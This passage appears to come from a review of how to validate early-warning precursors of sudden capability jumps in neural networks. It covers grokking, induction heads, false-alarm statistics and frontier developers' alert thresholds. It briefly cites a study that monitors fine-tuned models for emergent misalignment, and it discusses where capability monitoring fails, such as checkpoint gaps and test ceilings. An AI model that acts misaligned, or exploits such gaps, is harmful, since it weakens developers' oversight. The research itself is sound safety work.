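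Three of EWSNet's creators also worked on the lake study, so the poor result did not come from a rival group. Deb and colleagues had advised fine-tuning the network on simulations that resemble the target system, but the lake study did not do this. Fine-tuning might well help, but it requires a reasonable model of the lake, and O'Brien and colleagues ask whether such a model would be more informative than the network.

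Newer classifiers address other weaknesses. In *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025) designed a classifier for irregularly sampled records. In *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems*, Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2023) applied machine learning to abrupt climate shifts. These methods still depend on human choices, but many of those choices now concern the equations, noise level and scale of the training simulations. A fair test needs records not used in training or tuning, including many from systems that stayed stable.

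### Limiting the choices

The simplest protection is to fix the rule before seeing the data, as the researchers did with the alarm limits for Peter Lake in 2015. A preset rule lets researchers count hits and false alarms fairly, but it can still be a bad rule. It also has to cover every choice in the analysis. If a team fixes the alarm threshold but not the bandwidth, the data can still influence the result through the choice of bandwidth.

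If analysts did not set a rule beforehand, they can report every reasonable analysis. Suppose 40 of the 144 analyses in the earlier example show a significant rise. Analysts can then run all 144 on each surrogate dataset and see how often 40 or more show a significant rise. Because the analyses share the same data, even 120 that agreed would not be 120 independent confirmations. For the alarm threshold, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* recommends a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of collapses caught against the share of cases without a collapse that trigger a false alarm, at every possible threshold. A manager can then choose a threshold based on how much harm a missed collapse or a false alarm would do.

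Blind analysis is useful when analysts cannot avoid some judgment. A colleague removes the names and dates from the records and mixes treated systems with controls, and the analyst makes every choice before learning which is which. This would be easy with yeast or water fleas. In a lake experiment, the bloom would reveal which lake was fertilized, but the analyst could receive only the weeks before it, mixed with equally long stretches from the reference lake. With so few lakes, an experienced analyst might still recognize them.

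Preregistration means depositing a dated plan in a public registry before collecting the data. This lets outsiders check that researchers chose their rules beforehand. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards if they label that work as exploratory. It is unclear whether anyone has preregistered an experiment in this field. Researchers set the limits for Peter Lake before the alarm, but that alone is not preregistration. Compared with running a summer-long experiment on a whole lake, writing down the variables, bandwidth, window and threshold in a public plan would take very little work.

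## Small neural networks with a known jump in ability

Even a warning rule fixed in advance has to be tested on many systems, and few lakes are available for experiments. Small neural networks are much easier to replicate, because researchers can train the same network hundreds of times on a single computer. Some kinds suddenly gain an ability partway through training, so they could be used to test a capability precursor, an easier task or internal measurement whose change is meant to warn that an AI system will soon gain a more dangerous ability.

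A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that tend to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. A seed sets the random starting weights and often the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed are replicates, like two flasks of yeast grown on the same sugar.

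### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks can memorize their training examples and then, much later, learn the rule behind them, a delayed jump called grokking. In a typical version, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. It trains on perhaps 30 per cent of the 9,409 possible pairs and soon answers all of those correctly, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stays near the chance level of 1 per cent. Thousands of steps later, that accuracy climbs to nearly 100 per cent.

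Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network had learned to add numbers. The network represented the numbers as waves and added them by adding angles. Measures of this circuit improved gradually while test accuracy was still flat, which suggested that internal measures might give a warning of the jump.

Several settings affect when the jump comes:

- **Weight decay**, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, brings the jump forward. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, found an average jump at about step 3,400 with a weight decay of 1, and at about step 1,500 with a weight decay of 2.
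- **More training data** also brings it forward. When Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, raised the share of pairs used for training from 20 to 30 per cent, the jump moved from step 15,800 to step 3,800.
- **A lower learning rate**, which makes each training step smaller, delays it. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Across a hundredfold range of learning rates, the jump came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000.

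The seed matters too. Three of Xu's runs with identical settings jumped at steps 1,800, 4,000 and 16,000.

Testing for false alarms requires runs without a jump, which are easy to get. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), only 177 of 1,000 runs of one task ended with at least 95 per cent test accuracy. The preregistered experiment in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) included a control that stayed at chance.

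Grokking may be rare outside such experiments. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed. Researchers choose these networks, as they choose yeast in sucrose, because they already know that the system changes abruptly.

### What moves before test accuracy

Golwala's indicator measures how well a network's internal representations separate examples with different answers. It divides the distance between groups of examples by the spread within each group, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy passed 95 per cent.

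Some of that lead depends on using 95 per cent as the endpoint. In another set of five runs, Golwala found that test accuracy was already between 7 and 99 per cent 200 steps after the alarm. Someone watching for test accuracy to rise above 5 per cent might have had nearly as much warning. The lead also disappeared when the network trained on half of the pairs, and when it trained on 40 per cent of them, the alarm came 500 steps late.

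Xu's indicator, the commutator defect, measures whether the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, Xu trained on batch A and then batch B, and separately on B and then A:

D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| · |ηg_B|)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the final weights for the two orders, and the denominator is the product of the sizes of the two steps. If the slope of the loss is the same everywhere, the order makes no difference and D is zero. The alarm sounds when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. The alarm came before the jump in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on the command task, and in 14 or 15 of 15 on a task with nested brackets (Xu reports both 14 and 15).

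These alarms give little information about when the jump will come. On the command task they all sounded between steps 700 and 3,000, although the jumps came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. Xu emphasizes that the lead time grows more than proportionally with the time of the jump, with an exponent of 1.18. But an alarm that sounded at step 1,000 in every run would give nearly the same exponent, about 1.17, because it would lead a jump at step 2,000 by 1,000 steps and a jump at step 100,000 by 99,000. In runs that did not grok, the defect still rose 30- to 50-fold, enough to meet the tenfold part of the rule.

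Wang and colleagues did count false alarms. They tracked the network's confidence in the correct answers to 100 training examples, fitted a simple linear model to its changes, and raised an alarm when the model fitted unusually badly. With a rule-of-thumb threshold, the alarm detected four of five jumps but also went off in six of 12 runs without a jump. If a jump had a 10 per cent chance beforehand, an alarm would raise that to only 15 per cent. On a different group of seeds, the same rule detected no jumps.

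*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the largest test, an analysis of 466 grokking runs. For networks that classify handwritten digits, a combination of measures gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, with no false alarms from runs that had learned the wrong structure. On new preregistered runs, the lead was 18,000 steps. But the combination stopped working when Howe changed the training so that the size of the weights no longer tracked generalization.

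On arithmetic tasks, Howe found no rule that kept false alarms to 5 per cent. Networks blocked from generalizing appeared to make more progress than networks that were about to jump in ability. A preregistered check showed that another indicator, which had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, was mostly detecting Howe's changes to the training.

| Indicator | Runs with a jump | Runs without a jump | Rule fixed beforehand? | Lead, in steps |
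|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of answers (Golwala) | 8 | None | Yes, using one other seed | 950 on average |
| Order of training steps (Xu) | 27 on two tasks, up to 3 seeds per setting | Some, but apparently no false-alarm rate | Carried over from earlier work | 200 to 112,000 |
| Poor fit of a linear model (Wang and colleagues) | 5 | 12, half with false alarms | Yes, by rule of thumb | 1,068 (median) |
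| Combined measures, digits (Howe) | Part of 466 | Part of 466 | Yes, for the fresh runs | 18,000 (fresh runs) |

Other indicators have weaker support. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that a measure of how evenly a network uses its internal dimensions explained about half of the variation in the time left before grokking, based on 1,436 readings from only ten seeds. In *Less is More* (2025), the estimated number of dimensions in the network's representations fell in runs that grokked and stayed mostly flat in two that did not. Two runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

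### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how much room a network has to change its weights without doing much worse. If V is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, then approximately

V ∝ ε^λ

Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the volume by a factor of 100 if λ is 1, and by a factor of 10 billion if λ is 5. A solution with a low λ therefore has far more nearly equivalent settings around it.

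*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains grokking as a move between solutions that fit the training data almost equally well but have different coefficients. The underlying theory describes which solutions are most probable given a lot of data, but does not directly describe the path training takes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also calls measuring the coefficient "extremely non-trivial". Jesse Hoogland and colleagues have used it to identify stages of training, but Howe notes that they did so in retrospect. Nobody seems to have measured its lead time at a known false-alarm rate yet.

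### Induction heads

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Attention heads are components that select which earlier tokens the model uses. One type, the induction head, makes "Lovelace" more probable after "Ada" if "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in the text.

The circuit normally needs two heads in successive layers. A previous-token head marks each position with the token that came before it. The induction head then finds the position marked "Ada" and copies the token there. Catherine Olsson and colleagues described the sudden formation of these circuits in 2022 and identified the previous-token head as a precursor.

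Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when the jump comes:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps before the jump, B is the number of text passages per step, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for 16 passages per step and 780 for 512. Predicted and observed timings correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues also found that induction heads formed more weakly when fewer pairs of tokens repeated, and did not form at all with passages of 16 tokens or fewer.

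They repeated six of the settings with three seeds each and found little variation. The formula predicts when the jump will happen before training starts, but its prediction is the same for every seed.

### Forecasting the jump in each run

Howe tried to predict the remaining differences between seeds. The experiment used 30 small models trained on an artificial language with repeated passages, plus 15 that could not form induction heads. Ten of those 15 trained on text without repeated passages, and five had only one layer. The jump in ability came between training steps 5,650 and 7,400.

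The previous-token score measures how strongly an attention head attends to the preceding token. It passed 0.10 a median of 975 steps before the jump, and the seeds passed this threshold in almost exactly the same order as they jumped. A threshold on the loss ranked the seeds equally well but gave a median lead of only 50 steps.

Howe then fixed the rule that the jump would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new settings.

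| Test | Jumps within the forecast range | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting, seeds not used to set the range | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Language in which previous-token heads are useful anyway | Not tested with this range | 10 of 10 |

The last row is the most informative. In that language, the previous token helps predict the next one, so models form previous-token heads even when they have nothing to copy. The alarm failed completely on this comparison group, and the water-flea experiment had no group of this kind.

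A second rule, also written down beforehand, required a high previous-token score and a slight improvement in copying at the same time. It raised no false alarms in those ten blocked runs and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all 33 blocked runs in the study, the appropriate rule for each language raised no false alarms, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

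The fixed delay of about 975 steps also depended on the settings. Halving the learning rate more than doubled it. Howe replaced it with a ratio, forecasting the jump at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and this range contained all five jumps in another blind test. But the new forecast is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which is not much narrower than the full spread of jumps among the original 30 seeds.

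These results come from one author's preprint and cover one ability in very small models. The preregistration is in the author's own public repository. Evidence from larger models is consistent with these results. In seven sets of published checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), the previous-token head never formed after the ability did. Each setting had only one run, so the checkpoints could not be used to test whether the forecast works for individual seeds.

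### Does critical slowing down apply to training?

Critical slowing down requires a steady state that the system can recover to and an external condition that changes. A network in training is still moving towards lower loss, and no external condition changes in a standard grokking run. The jump in ability can therefore happen without a tipping point.

A simple equation shows how. Let x be the strength of a useful circuit that grows in proportion to its own strength until it nears its maximum of 1:

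dx/dt = x(1 − x)

If x starts at one millionth, it takes 11.6 time units to reach 10 per cent and only another 4.4 to reach 90 per cent. A plot would show a long plateau and then a jump. But x is leaving an unstable state, so small disturbances grow from the start of the plateau, and there is no recovery that could slow down.

Variance across replicate runs would still rise. A run whose circuit starts ten times weaker jumps 2.3 time units later, so for a while some runs have jumped and others have not. The variance is largest around the middle of the jump, so its peak gives no advance warning. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports that the variance of solution length similarly peaked together with the jump in accuracy during training.

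Some evidence on induction heads is consistent with gradual growth. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the examples in the period when the heads normally appear.

In other accounts, training is closer to a steady state. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simplified network that is trapped in a poor solution until random differences between batches push it out. The expected time to escape grows exponentially with batch size and shrinks as the learning rate rises. This escape is like a chance shift in a lake. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) notes that critical slowing down may be weak or absent before such escapes. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) also lists accounts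 with a true critical point and one with slow, glass-like relaxation and no phase transition. It is too early to say which account is right.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used a fixed rule, and included runs that never jump, to test whether rising variance or autocorrelation gives advance warning of grokking or induction heads. The closest is *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), which compared early oscillations of the training loss, including their variance, in runs that did and did not grok, but did not test for a rise over time. Golwala reports that the variance of the separation ratio fell 1,696-fold after grokking, but this conflicts with the paper's other figures. The coefficient of variation only halved while the ratio rose sharply, so the variance must have increased.

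Disturbing a network directly is a more promising test. Wang and colleagues added equal amounts of random noise to the weights at different times, and the network's behaviour changed about three times as much when their indicator was high. They compared only four runs with five, and measured the size of the deviation but not how long it lasted. Researchers can copy a network exactly, unlike a lake, so they could disturb one copy and measure how long it takes to match the other again. They could also let networks settle under several fixed levels of weight decay, as the yeast researchers did with dilution.

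Similar claims exist for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on narrower data. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites work by Arnold and Lörch (2025) in which the gradient, a measure of how strongly training pushes on the weights, peaked well before the model's behaviour changed. It also cites Hennick and Corlouer (2026) for a warning based on critical slowing down during training. Howe objects that they reported neither a lead time nor a false-alarm rate.

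Some researchers use "critical slowing down" to describe a comparison between networks. In *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024), training took longer as network width approached a critical value. This is not a warning over time, because a model with one billion weights and another with two billion are separate systems, and neither recovers from a disturbance to the other. A rolling window across model sizes therefore has no meaning in the theory, although small models may still help predict larger ones in other ways.

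### Jumps created by the scoring rule

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model has to produce ten digits and gets credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, steady improvement on single digits looks like this:

| Accuracy on each digit | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
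| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The final score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though nothing inside the model changes suddenly. If this is what happened, accuracy on single digits would be an excellent precursor. The choice of metric also affects how grokking looks. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) plots accuracy and loss for the same run, and accuracy reaches its maximum while the loss is still above zero.

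All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump. Howe measured copying in the published Pythia language models on a continuous scale, as the gain in the log-probability of repeated tokens. Between one checkpoint and the next, repetition went from making a token about 2 per cent more probable to making it roughly 16,000 times more probable. The second checkpoint had about twice as much training, so the change may have been less abrupt than it looks.

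*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models of each size on addition, using different random seeds, and found that they often fell into two groups, one that could handle longer numbers and one that could not. A plot of ability against model size could look smooth or show a jump, depending on the seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found the same kind of randomness during training, using ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned a particular attention pattern.

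All-or-nothing scoring is the right measure for some dangerous abilities, since a program meant to break into a computer either works or doesn't. A smooth underlying score would make such an ability easier to forecast, but the ability's arrival would be just as important.

### Predicting larger models by fine-tuning smaller ones

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked whether models that still score no better than chance on a task can be used to predict when larger models will succeed at it. They found that fine-tuning small models on the task made the jump in ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples shifted it further. They fitted a curve to this shift and used it to estimate where the jump would occur without fine-tuning.

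They tested the method on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and grammar, on which larger models had already shown the jump. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. That is useful if the next model is only slightly larger, but a tenfold increase in computation would be outside the tested range.

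No published follow-up appears to have extended that range or measured how often the method predicts a jump that doesn't happen. If models of the same size can have or lack an ability by chance, as the later work on seeds suggests, a forecast for the next model has to be a probability, and checking it would take several models of each size. That is practical for networks that train in minutes, but hardly for the largest language models.

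## What validating an AI capability precursor would require

To decide how to act on a precursor, a developer needs to know its hit rate (the share of jumps in ability that it predicts), false-alarm rate and lead time. Howe measured all three for one ability in very small models. A broader study would need the features that made the best ecological experiments convincing, some of which are easier to provide for neural networks than for yeast or lakes.

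### Dating the jump independently

The yeast researchers could judge their warning signals because they had mapped the fold separately. For a neural network, the equivalent is a test of the ability itself, with a pass mark that doesn't depend on the precursor.

The threshold for dating a jump in ability is easy to get wrong. Howe first dated a jump to when a run reached half of its own maximum score, but one outlying reading late in training distorted the date. The replacement rule required a fixed score at two evaluations in a row. A rule also has to cover abilities that fade, since a published 70-million-parameter model partly lost its copying ability late in training.

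### Runs that jump and runs that don't

Drake and Griffen used 30 water-flea populations per group, and training runs with different seeds can likewise serve as replicates. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes a way to get many such runs from larger models with little compute. The researchers took trained Qwen2.5 language models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained 80 copies on each of several mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions.

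With 5 per cent questions in the training data, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model could not answer in the required format, and above 20 per cent all of them could. The 10 per cent mixture is the most useful for validation, because some copies gained the ability and others didn't under identical settings. An alarm that separates these two groups can't just be responding to the data, whereas the water fleas' indicators may have been responding to the food cuts. However, the copies share most of their starting weights and are relearning something the original model could do.

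Some runs without a jump would have jumped with more training, so an alarm in one of them may be correct. Howe counts these separately from blocked runs, in which the ability cannot form. In some of the blocked runs, the precursor should be useful for something else, as it was in the language where Howe's first rule failed.

### More than one driver

The yeast signals were weaker under sucrose loss than under dilution, so a precursor also needs testing under different data mixtures, learning rates and model sizes. Howe's combined alarm for digit networks failed after a change in training, but a simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning. Adding a limit on the size of the weights, taken from earlier work and not fitted to the new data, gave 12,400 steps. Fitting an alarm closely to one training recipe can therefore make it worse under another.

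### Fixing the rule and acting on it

Before the test runs begin, researchers should fix the alarm threshold, the forecast range and the standard for success, as the Peter Lake team did with its alarm limits. They should also choose simple baselines, such as an alarm at a fixed training step. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which concerns failures within a single response from a language model, compares warnings with random alarms that have the same false-alarm rate. Some random alarms will precede a failure by chance, so a useful precursor has to outperform them.

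An alarm can detect a change well without giving advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested an alarm for models that begin to behave badly during fine-tuning. The alarm came before the change in four of 24 runs, at the same time in 16 and after it in four, so the median lead was zero.

At Peter Lake, nobody could know whether the bloom would have faded without the halt. With a neural network, researchers can solve this problem by copying the network when the warning appears. They continue training one copy as before and withhold the relevant examples from the other. The first copy shows whether the jump in capability was coming, and the second shows whether withholding the examples at that point was early enough to prevent it.

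### How many control runs

If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent control runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Control runs, none with a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
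| 300 | 1.0% |

If n runs produce no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3/n for large n, or 1 per cent for 300 runs. A single false alarm in 300 runs would raise the limit to 1.6 per cent, and the researchers would then need about 470 runs in total, with no further false alarms, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

The difference between a 10 per cent and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate matters because a developer would watch for many abilities at once. With 20 independent alarms, each with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm during a run, 88 per cent of runs would have at least one. If the chance were 1 per cent for each alarm, 18 per cent of runs would.

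Estimating a hit rate precisely also requires a large sample. If an alarm catches 24 of 30 jumps, its true hit rate could be from about 61 to 92 per cent. If it catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74 to 85 per cent.

These calculations count runs rather than checkpoints because checkpoints from one run resemble each other. The choice of unit can also change what counts as an error. The fine-tuning alarm's false-positive rate of 2.0 per cent was based on five false positives, all from runs that later crossed the danger level, so scoring by run would make them early warnings.

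### Checkpoints and ceilings

A precursor that appears 1,000 steps before a jump is useful only if someone measures it in that interval. Measuring every 100 steps delays the alarm by 50 steps on average, and measuring every 2,000 steps would miss the interval in half of the runs. At 1 billion tokens of training text, the published model OLMo-2 had the precursor for copying but could not yet copy. It could by the next checkpoint Howe used, at 21 billion tokens, so the true lead could be anything up to 20 billion tokens.

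*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, points out that if slightly more training can produce an ability, tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model. Testing also takes time. METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks they can complete. One such evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If training continued during the evaluation, a warning that would otherwise come ten days before a jump in ability could arrive after it.

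A test also stops being useful when models reach its ceiling. METR records how long human experts need for each task and fits a curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50 per cent success. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task in the test. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

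METR (2026) had already tried to raise the measurement ceiling in January, when it increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human task times might lower the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

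Tests can also be too hard. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of the evaluations useful. If every model scores zero, the test cannot show which one is closest to succeeding. A developer who replaces a test because it is too easy or too hard also has to validate the new one, since the old test's hit rate and lead time don't apply to it.

### An illustrative study

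The design below is an illustration, not a published protocol. It uses small language models and 14 abilities, such as copying repeated text or adding numbers longer than those in training. The researchers develop their method on four abilities and hold out the other ten.

| Part | Runs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Development: 4 abilities × 3 data mixtures × 10 seeds, plus 60 blocked runs | 180 | Nothing yet; used to choose thresholds and forecast ranges |
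| Blind test: 10 held-out abilities × 3 data mixtures × 10 seeds | 300 | Hit rate and lead time |
| Blocked runs: 10 held-out abilities × 30 seeds | 300 | False-alarm rate |
| Copies of 60 runs made when the alarm sounds, with the relevant data withheld | 60 | Whether acting on the alarm works |

In half of the blocked runs for each ability, the precursor would be useful for another purpose. Half of the blind runs would use a learning rate that no development run had used. Researchers would measure the precursor often enough to fit at least ten measurements into the shortest interval between alarm and jump that they had seen during development.

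Each held-out ability needs its own precursor, because a circuit that helps with copying does not predict arithmetic. The study therefore tests a method for choosing precursors. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) suggests one possible method, which is to identify the skills that a dangerous ability requires and treat them as the last red line before it. A necessary skill always comes first, so an alarm based on it should catch every jump, but it may not give a useful lead time or a low false-alarm rate. For example, a model has to read code before it can find security flaws in it, but it may learn to read code years earlier.

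Abilities are also the replicates for judging a recipe. If the recipe works for all ten held-out abilities, it might still work for only 74 per cent of all abilities. Showing that it works for at least 90 per cent would take 29 successes on 29 abilities. Extra seeds can't make up for too few abilities, just as extra sensor readings can't make up for too few lakes. The 1 per cent limit from 300 blocked runs applies to the average across abilities, while the limit for a single ability, with 30 runs, is 9.5 per cent.

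The compute required depends on model size. Howe trained 118 language models on one consumer graphics card, but they had only one or two layers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used sets of ten seeds for models of up to 410 million parameters. Replication is therefore possible at that size, though 840 runs would take much more compute.

### From small models to a frontier run

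A frontier training run, which produces one of the most capable models of its time, resembles a single lake. Few runs are comparable to it, and it has no matched control run in which the ability is blocked from forming. Howe makes the same point and suggests that developers build a library of such blocked runs, which is possible in principle at any scale.

The main argument for starting with small models is that finding out whether an alarm fails there takes little compute. If it raises false alarms in two-layer networks whose abilities researchers understand, there is little reason to trust it in a frontier model. Small models may also reveal an ability while it is still rare across runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, some runs succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did. With 10 per cent questions, copies of the smaller Qwen model split into successes and failures,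 while copies of a model three times as large consistently learned the format. If 5 per cent of small runs gain an ability, a single run would probably miss it, but 59 seeds would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one success.

Large models may, however, gain the same ability in another way. In Howe's first design, even a tiny model could copy repeated text by using its position, without the usual circuit, and Howe had to vary the distance between repetitions to prevent this. An alarm tied to the usual circuit would presumably have missed models that copied by position. Frontier models have many more layers, and they can also gain abilities after initial training, for example by learning to reason step by step.

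A test of an easier task might transfer better than a measurement of a circuit, because it does not assume a particular mechanism. But in the copying experiment, the gradual improvement in behaviour before the jump was almost uncorrelated with when the jump came (−0.03), while the circuit measurement predicted the order of the jumps almost perfectly. The circuit measurement may therefore be less likely to work beyond small models, even though it gave the better forecast in them.

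The objection about other routes weakens the evidence from a success in small models much more than the evidence from a failure. Researchers could repeat the blind test at several intermediate model sizes, with fewer seeds at each. If the hit rate held steady across a thousandfold range of sizes, that would be some evidence that the alarm would work at the next size up. Researchers would have good reason not to rely on the alarm in a frontier run if the hit rate fell steadily as models grew.

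### How developers use early-warning evaluations

Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level of ability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now sets alert thresholds for these levels. An alert is meant to trigger if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment, so the lead time must be at least as long as the gap between assessments. Evaluation results and expert judgment can both contribute to an alert.

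After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the capability level and plans a response. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. Changing the threshold is reasonable for managing risk, but calculating an error rate would require keeping the original alert on record as a false alarm. It is unclear whether Google or any other developer has published a hit rate, false-alarm rate or lead time for such alerts.

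Developers could collect some of this evidence without halting training. Tighter security after an alert does not change what the model can do, so a later assessment can still show whether the alert was right. At Peter Lake, by contrast, researchers responded to the alarm by removing the cause of the predicted bloom.

OpenAI's model Astra is one case of a warning followed by a threshold crossing. The company first judged that Astra might reach its Critical level of cybersecurity ability. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its safety framework after Astra neared that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. One case cannot give a hit rate, and this one may not have been a forecast, because the company gathered more evidence in between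 and Astra may already have had the ability when the first warning came.

In November, OpenAI proposed a common measure for such thresholds. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a change in a narrow ability may barely affect it. If the ability makes the correct token 100 times more probable, but only for one token in 100,000, perplexity falls by about 0.005 per cent. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are also hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot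 verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

For some thresholds, even the date of the crossing is in dispute. Anthropic set one at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, the company did not believe its models had reached that point. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR later estimated Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, which by a simple count puts AI's contribution just below the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that the threshold appears to have been crossed already.

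Nobody can calculate how early a warning came without an agreed date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily settle the date.
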